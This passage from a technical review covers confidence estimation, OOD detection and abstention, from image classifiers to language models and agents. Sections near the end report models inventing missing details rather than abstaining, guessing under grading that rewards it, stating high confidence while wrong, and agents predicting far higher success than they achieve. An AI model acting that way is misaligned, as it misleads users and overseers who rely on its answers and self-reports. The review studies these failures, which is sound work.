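Suppose a classifier gets 120 of 1,000 validation images wrong, and 120 images have an MSP below 0.62. The threshold is then 0.62. If 260 of 1,000 new images score below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 26%.

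The images below the threshold need not be the ones the classifier gets wrong. On validation data, the number of right answers below the threshold equals the number of wrong answers above it, so the two mistakes cancel out. The estimate stays correct on new data only if they still cancel:

| 1,000 images from | Below 0.62 and wrong | Below 0.62 and right | Above 0.62 and wrong | Estimated error | True error |
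|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data | 70 | 50 | 50 | 12% | 12% |
| New camera, first case | 170 | 90 | 90 | 26% | 26% |
| New camera, second case | 170 | 90 | 190 | 26% | 36% |

Without labels, the operator sees only that 260 images fall below the threshold, and cannot tell the second case from the first.

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with other methods on many kinds of shift. One of these methods estimates the error rate as the share of inputs on which two separately trained networks disagree. DoC here is the version without the fitted line. The table gives the average error in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the original data:

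| New data | Average confidence | DoC | Disagreement | ATC with MSP | ATC with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Animals, familiar sub-classes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
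| Animals, new sub-classes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 14.5 | 11.4 |

ATC was the most accurate method in every row, although neither score was consistently better to use with it. Its main weakness shows in the last row, where the estimates were off by 11 points or more. The new animals in that row belonged to classes the network knew, but they were of kinds missing from its training data.

The comparison is a little unfair to DoC because it omits the fitted line that had helped in the original tests. Garg and colleagues therefore added one, fitted using labeled images of the familiar animals. This reduced DoC's error on the new animals from 24.4 to 13.3 points, while ATC's error was 10.2 points without a fitted line.

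They also proved that ATC works in a simple artificial problem with two measurements, one that always indicates the right class and one that is only correlated with it. If the second becomes less predictive, a classifier that relies on it makes more errors, but ATC's estimate still approaches the true accuracy as the sample grows. If the range of the reliable measurement shrinks, however, ATC overestimates accuracy.

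### The same inputs with different error rates

No method that estimates accuracy from unlabeled data can work for every shift, because such data don't show how often each kind of input belongs to each class. Garg and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift also determine the label probabilities for every new input. Estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best classifier for the new data.

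They illustrate this with two overlapping Gaussian classes, but one yes-or-no sign is enough. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a disease. An X-ray shows a shadow in 90% of the patients who have it and 30% of those who do not, and a classifier diagnoses the disease whenever there is a shadow. At a second hospital, 78% of the X-rays show a shadow, compared with 60% at the first. There are at least two possible reasons:

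| Hospital | Patients with the disease | X-rays with a shadow | Classifier's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Second, if the disease is more common but looks the same | 80% | 78% | 14% |
| Second, if a shadow is as likely to mean disease as before | 61% | 78% | 22% |

The unlabeled X-rays are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only them and the first hospital's data must give the same estimate for both. A classifier calibrated at the first hospital has a confidence of 75% when an X-ray shows a shadow and 87.5% when it doesn't. Its average confidence at the second hospital is 78%, which gives an estimated error rate of 22%. This estimate is correct in one case and eight points too high in the other.

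An engineer who knows what kind of change has occurred can calculate the error rate by reweighting the labeled data. Otherwise, choosing a method means making an assumption about the change. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that LEAP, a newer method, had done well when class frequencies changed, but nobody had tested it under covariate shift.

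### Limiting false alarms over a stream

Accuracy estimates describe a whole batch, but many monitors must flag or accept each input as it arrives. With a fixed threshold, the number of false alarms grows with the number of inputs, and if OOD inputs are rare, most flags will be false. *An Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Zou and Liu, 2025) instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false alarms. With a 10% limit, at least nine in ten flags should, on average, be real OOD inputs.

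Their procedure, g-LOND, generalizes LOND, which Javanmard and Montanari (2015) introduced in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*. LOND is a general statistical procedure that takes a stream of p-values and decides on each in turn. To use it for OOD detection, an operator first has to convert the confidence scores into p-values, for example by comparing each one with the scores of n ID calibration inputs. If j of these score as low as the new input or lower, its p-value is

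p = (j + 1) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means that few familiar inputs look so unfamiliar. Under LOND, the monitor flags input number t if its p-value is at most

α · γ_t · max(1, R)

where α is the limit on the false discovery rate, R is the number of earlier flags, and the constants γ₁, γ₂, … add up to at most one. More flags make the threshold more lenient, because the monitor can afford more false alarms if it has also found more OOD inputs.

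The p-values all come from the same calibration set, so they are not independent. If that set happens to contain too few low scores, many p-values will be too small at once. Ma and colleagues prove that g-LOND keeps the false discovery rate within the limit however the p-values depend on one another. They also prove that its false positive rate approaches zero, but only if the scores follow a distribution from a Gaussian-like family.

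Each p-value must still be valid, meaning an ID input should get a p-value of 0.01 or less at most 1% of the time. This holds if live ID inputs resemble the calibration inputs, but a new scanner can make the p-values invalid. *A Closer Look at Generalized BH Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Wu and Liu, 2025), which covers a related version for batches, also stresses the importance of the calibration set.

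Limiting false alarms over a long stream can mean missing most of the OOD inputs. Suppose a LOND monitor has a limit of 10%, constants γ_t = 6/(π²t²) and 9,999 calibration inputs. Its threshold starts at 0.061 and, if it flags none of the first 24 inputs, falls below 0.0001 at the 25th. No p-value can be smaller than 0.0001 with this calibration set, so the monitor can't flag that input or any later one. Constants that shrink more slowly only postpone this, because they must still add up to at most one. *A Regret Perspective on Online Multiple Testing* (2026) proves that LOND's expected number of misses can grow in proportion to the length of the stream.

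As in other OOD tests, flagging an ID input that the classifier gets wrong counts as a false alarm.

### Tests on medical data

Most recent medical tests of these methods use stored data rather than results from daily hospital use. In October 2026, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues published *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. They trained a classifier for seven kinds of skin lesion on one dataset of photographs, then tested estimates of its accuracy on seven datasets from other institutions. They also used corrupted CIFAR images, for a total of 197 distribution shifts.

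Some lesions are much rarer than others, and classifiers trained on such data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. A single correction can make these mistakes cancel out on validation data, but they may stop canceling when the mixture of classes changes. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues therefore fitted a separate correction for each predicted class. For ATC, this means one threshold per class. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates in percentage points:

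| Method | One correction for all classes | One correction per class |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| DoC | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| ATC | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Temperature scaling, then ATC | 4.5 | 2.9 |

A classifier may have high accuracy on skin lesions even if it misses every melanoma. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues also estimated sensitivity, the share of each class that the classifier finds. Separate corrections reduced the average error of these estimates from 20.4 to 15.0 points across the same tasks. An error of 15 points could still mean that a classifier estimated to find 85% of melanomas finds only 70%.

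Another approach raises an alarm whenever new images differ statistically from old ones. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested whether such alarms indicate harm. They altered 2,000 chest X-rays in 30 ways, including changes in brightness, blur and rotation, and gave them to two existing classifiers. An alarm monitoring the features went off in 97% of the tests, and one monitoring the logits went off in 52%.

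They then changed the features only in directions that do not affect the classifier's outputs, so the change could not cause any errors. The feature alarm correctly detected the change in all six tests, while the logit alarm went off in none.

Whether a signal predicted harm depended on how Badea and colleagues measured the harm. The change in average predicted probability was the best predictor of the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true labels. Its error was less than half that of a baseline that assumed the average harm seen in other tests. For the loss in diagnostic AUROC, however, its error was 63% larger than the baseline's. Both classifiers fell short of the researchers' quality standard, but two others that met it gave similar results in the tests that changed only the features.

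Badea and colleagues also cite a study of a large real-world series of chest X-rays, in which monitors detected changes in the data that did not show up in the classifier's overall performance. A hospital could respond to such an alarm by checking its equipment while continuing to use the classifier.

Confidence can also determine which predictions a doctor should review. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* (2026) tests this with models that predict whether intensive care patients will die or have a long stay, using the records of 5,000 patients from one database and 5,000 from another that covers about 200 hospitals. The proposed rule combined calibrated confidence with scores for explanation quality and agreement with medical guidelines. Within each model, its decisions matched those of confidence alone in at least 99.4% of cases, so the other two scores added almost nothing.

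The researchers also set a confidence threshold with a guaranteed limit on the error rate. When predicting whether patients would die, the models could make 86% to 97% of predictions without a doctor's review, with an error rate of at most 10%. But that limit may be easy to meet. If 10% of patients die, a model that predicts survival for everyone meets it while missing every death. When predicting long stays, the main model could make an average of only 15% of predictions without review, even with a limit of 20%.

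## Confidence and abstention in language models, 2020 to 2026

A classifier chooses from a fixed list, but a language model can write any text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This complicates confidence scores because the same answer can be worded in many ways, so each wording can be improbable even when the model almost always gives that answer. A model can also assign high probability to a false sentence. And a model trained on much of the web has no clear boundary beyond which an input counts as OOD.

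### Questions from unfamiliar sources

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied a task still close to classification. Their model, a version of BERT, answers a question by selecting a phrase from an accompanying passage, so it has a finite list of options and an MSP. They trained it on SQuAD, which contains questions about Wikipedia articles, and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from another dataset, such as trivia or questions about news stories.

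The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right and 18% to 48% of the unfamiliar ones, so an OOD detector that rejected every unfamiliar question would discard many right answers. At an MSP of about 0.6, 80% of answers to SQuAD questions were right but only 45% of answers to unfamiliar ones, so a single MSP threshold let through too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

Kamath and colleagues trained a separate error predictor, much like ConfidNet, but its training data included questions from a different unfamiliar dataset than the one in the test. The predictor combines many small decision trees. Its inputs are the five highest softmax probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. The table gives average results over 20 pairs of unfamiliar datasets:

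| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Error predictor, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor, trained on SQuAD and unfamiliar questions | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| MSP averaged over 30 dropout runs | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Error predictor with dropout | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

With the error predictor, the model could answer about 630 more of the 8,000 test questions than with MSP at the same accuracy. Most of that gain did not require unfamiliar questions. Averaging MSP over dropout runs did slightly better than the error predictor, but it takes 30 times as much computation. When all the test questions came from one source, the error predictor had almost no advantage, because MSP ranks answers fairly well within a source.

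Free text is also harder to grade. For one pair of datasets, Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident answers that had been marked wrong. In 62, the model had given a valid alternative or selected a phrase that differed slightly from the reference answer.

### Unfamiliar articles and bad summaries

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested the same scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs and for deciding which outputs to show. They trained a model to summarize BBC articles, then gave it articles from other publishers, Reddit stories and chat dialogues. The model summarized some CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted".

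The natural counterpart of MSP for such a model is perplexity, which depends on the probability p_t that the model gave to each of the T tokens it wrote:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p_t)

If the model writes two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, as if it had chosen each token from four equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means the model is more confident.

Ren and colleagues compared this with the distance between the model's features for a summary and its features for the training summaries. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to summaries of general web pages, so a summary counts as unfamiliar only if it is farther from the training summaries than from the web-page summaries.

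They also asked people to rate summaries from 1 to 5. The last two columns of the table give the rank correlation between each score and these ratings. The correlation is 1 if the score and the ratings order the summaries identically and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Score | OOD AUROC, CNN and Daily Mail | OOD AUROC, Reddit | Correlation with quality, BBC only | Correlation with quality, all sources |
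|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 42.4% | 90.9% | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 95.8% | 99.8% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Sum of the two percentile ranks | – | – | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Perplexity was worse than chance at detecting CNN and Daily Mail articles, because the model was more confident on them than on BBC articles. The distance score detected them easily but was almost useless for telling good BBC summaries from bad ones. Image classifiers show the same conflict between detecting novelty and predicting correctness, and for summarization, as for image classification, a combination of scores did best on the mixture. Perplexity also became less informative as inputs became less familiar, and its correlation with quality was only 0.07 on chat dialogues.

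In a similar test on translation, none of the scores distinguished legal texts from the training data. The legal texts shared much of their vocabulary with that data, and the model translated them well, so a monitor that flagged them would have withheld good translations.

### Counting the answer options

Ren and colleagues could compare inputs with a specific training set. A general language model may already have been trained on news, law and chat, so researchers often treat the dataset used for its last round of training as in-distribution (ID) and any other dataset as out-of-distribution (OOD). Two such datasets may hardly differ, and a detail of the test can then determine the result. *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (McNamara, 2026) reports a case where the number of answer options did so.

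Evidential deep learning trains a model to output an amount of evidence e_k, zero or more, for each of K options. Its measure of ignorance is vacuity:

vacuity = K / S, where S = (e₁ + 1) + … + (e_K + 1)

With four options and 16 units of evidence in total, S is 20 and the vacuity is 0.20. If the evaluation code counts five options but keeps the same S, the vacuity becomes 0.25, although neither the question nor the model has changed. If this miscount affects only the OOD questions, it makes all of them look less familiar.

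McNamara trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on four-option science questions and used another set of science questions, ARC-Challenge, as OOD data:

| Options counted for ID questions | Options counted for OOD questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 58.1% |
| 4 | 5 | 85.1% |
| 4 | 8 | 92.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 58.1% |

The mismatch came from published code. Several projects counted five options per ARC question, although 99.5% of the questions have four. With the right count, one published method's AUROC on the easier ARC questions fell from 96% to 60%. Its AUROC on mathematics questions, which differ more from the training data, was still 86.5%. The error applied equally to all methods within each project, so it does not overturn their rankings, but it makes vacuity look like a much better OOD detector than it is.

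### Token probabilities

Most confidence scores for general language models are designed to predict errors rather than detect novel inputs. The score that requires the least compute uses the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, but multiplying them gives long answers lower scores. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.77 and a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.36. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the tokens' log probabilities.

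Averaging does not account for the different ways a model can word the same answer. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 35% of the time and "The capital is Paris" 20% of the time. The most probable wording has a probability of only 0.40, but the three wordings give the same answer and have a total probability of 0.95.

Probable text can also be false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use birthdays as an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A model can learn what a birthday looks like, but no pattern links a person to a date, so it may produce a plausible wrong one. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has learned only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

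Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording because each option has a single letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that the letter probabilities of a 52-billion-parameter model were well calibrated on a wide range of questions. But when they replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got much worse, because the model chose that option too rarely. Models further trained on human feedback were overconfident, but a softmax temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests.

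Token probabilities can also predict when a model will abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. The model's temperature-scaled confidence in the first round had an effect on abstention about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or the other predictors tested.

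### Asking a model to check its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues also turned free-text answers into a true-or-false question. Their score, P(True), takes three steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A second prompt shows it the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false.
3. The probability of the token for "true" is the confidence score.

A single token now covers all the wordings of "true", but the model has to recognize its own mistakes. Without worked examples in the prompt, most scores were close to 50%. Including 20 examples improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers for comparison made it better at judging short answers, but helped less with long ones such as computer programs.

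A related score, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", estimates whether the model can answer a question before it tries. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each training question and trained the model to predict the share that were right. After training on trivia, P(IK) had an AUROC of 86% on new trivia questions, but 69% on programming tasks and 61% on completing stories. Adding those tasks to the training raised the AUROC to 88% for programming and 85% for stories. Like other learned error predictors, P(IK) works best on the kinds of input it was trained on.

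### Stated confidence

Users of a commercial model often cannot see its token probabilities, but they can ask it how sure it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions, asking for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 on each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact words of well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

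The Brier score here is the average squared error of the stated confidence, so lower is better. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% should score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest scores, both 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and often stated a confidence of 80% to 100% when it was wrong.

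A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, and the volunteer was less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro but much better at telling which answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right and would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% every time, so varying its confidence improved its score by 0.040. The volunteer got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 with a constant confidence of 70.5%, so the improvement was 0.103.

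Newer models have since replaced the 15 in this test. Within each generation, the larger model had the better Brier score. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at the high one.

### Semantic entropy

Sampling several answers to the same question and seeing whether they agree gives another signal. The simplest version of the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), works as follows:

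1. Sample ten answers to the question, with enough randomness for them to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as judged by a language model.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p_c ln p_c, where p_c is the share of answers in group c.

Suppose the ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one. The semantic entropy is

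−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The semantic entropy of ten answers is zero if they all mean the same thing and 2.30 if no two do. Entropy that counts each wording as a different answer could be 2.30 even if all ten answers were "Paris" in different sentences.

Entropy and the share of the largest group can rank sets of answers differently. Two groups of five have an entropy of 0.69, which is lower than that of the seven-two-one split, so entropy ranks the even split as more certain even though its largest group is smaller.

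Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia, biology, arithmetic and other questions, using six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 69.8% for P(True) and 69.1% for entropy based on wording. A predictor trained on the model's features reached 68.7% and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller for today's much larger models.

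A long answer contains many claims, and two biographies of the same person may differ because they mention different facts. The researchers therefore split each of GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into separate claims and, for each claim, had a language model write questions that the claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and checked whether these agreed with the claim. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

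Semantic entropy misses any falsehood that the model repeats consistently. If the training data contain a common misconception, all ten answers may agree on it, and the entropy is zero, the same as for a well-known fact. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all repeat it. Sampling more answers cannot expose such errors. The method can detect errors that vary between samples, as when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and it gave three different wrong dates.

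The method can also group answers incorrectly. When some answers gave a launch date as 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998, it treated them as different and flagged a correct answer.

### Tests that reward guessing

A model may have a useful confidence signal and still answer when it should abstain. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

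They propose that each test state a confidence target t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and a model with confidence P expects to score

P − 3(1 − P) = 4P − 3

This is positive only when P is above 0.75. The rule is the one Chow published in 1957, with points in place of losses. The usual grading sets t to zero, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering every question.

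*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge with a penalty of this kind. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. In the first results, from November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By late 2026, Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, gave Claude Fable 5.2 an index of 67.

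Comparing the index with accuracy shows how much of this progress came from more correct answers and how much from fewer guesses. The table uses successive 2026 leaderboards from Artificial Analysis, which has revised the board over time, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Model | Right answers | Index | Wrong answers | Share of questions not answered correctly that got a wrong answer |
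|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than the earlier models and abstained on a larger share of the others. But it still gave a wrong answer to more than half of those others instead of abstaining.

The last column is what the benchmark calls the hallucination rate. A model can keep this rate low by abstaining almost every time its confidence is low. On one 2026 leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, with the lowest rate, 1%. Like selective risk, the rate means little unless it is reported with the share of questions the model answers.

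### Questions that nobody could answer

A model should abstain from some questions however much it knows, such as how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the user hasn't stated the dog's weight. Kamath and colleagues found that recognizing such questions is a different task from predicting errors. Their error predictor scored 54.0% at identifying SQuAD questions that the passage did not answer, compared with 48.9% for always giving the most common response.

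*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some had false premises or unknown answers, and others lacked necessary details. For some of the mathematics and science questions, the researchers deleted the information that came before the final question. They measured the share of unanswerable questions on which each of 20 models abstained, counting a request for clarification or an explanation of what was missing as abstention. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

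Larger models abstained hardly any better than smaller ones. Models trained to reason step by step did worse than the models they were built from, even on mathematics, with abstention falling by 24% on average. They often invented information that was missing from the question. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions but did not improve its abstention, and sometimes made it worse.

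The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding only correct final answers in training makes models too definite, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about tests. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

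The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, but the problem has persisted. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested reasoning models from six families and found that they still tended to abstain less well than their ordinary versions. The reasoning models also wrote at least as much reasoning about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. Training that rewards efficient reasoning improved abstention.

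These results are compatible with the gain from reasoning in ConfidenceBench because the tasks differ. In ConfidenceBench, the model had to choose one of four options and could express doubt as a number, whereas AbstentionBench required it to identify unanswerable questions without being asked to.

### Agents that predict their own success

An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files and running code. If a task requires 50 actions to succeed, and each has an independent 99% chance of success, the agent finishes the task only 61% of the time. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) notes that most methods score only the final action, and instead uses the token probabilities from the whole series.

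Agents' own estimates of success are usually too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for these estimates before, during and after each task. Some agents succeeded 22% of the time but predicted 77%. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, even though the reviewer had more information. The difference was not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration.

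*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also found that agents on long, specialized tasks were overconfident on average. Reasoning barely changed their overconfidence, but more information about how to do the task reduced it. The agents were also poor at judging when to rely on help. On astronomy questions, they rarely declined to use a weaker specialist, even though they should have answered with their own underlying model.

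Training can improve an agent's confidence estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent attempted each simulated household task several times and stated its confidence at every step. Training rewarded the agent when its confidence matched whether the whole attempt succeeded, rather than whether the current step was right. This reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate.

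The trained agent's confidence scores identified, from the first step, which tasks it would probably fail, but they were worse at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task. Scores can have this weakness and still be well calibrated with a high overall AUROC. Suppose an agent attempts an easy task and a hard task ten times each, succeeding nine times at the easy one and once at the hard one. If it assigns a confidence of 0.9 to each easy attempt and 0.1 to each hard one, it is perfectly calibrated and its overall AUROC is 90%, but its AUROC within each task is 50%. An operator could use these scores to decide to give the hard task to a person, but not to find the failed attempt at the easy task.
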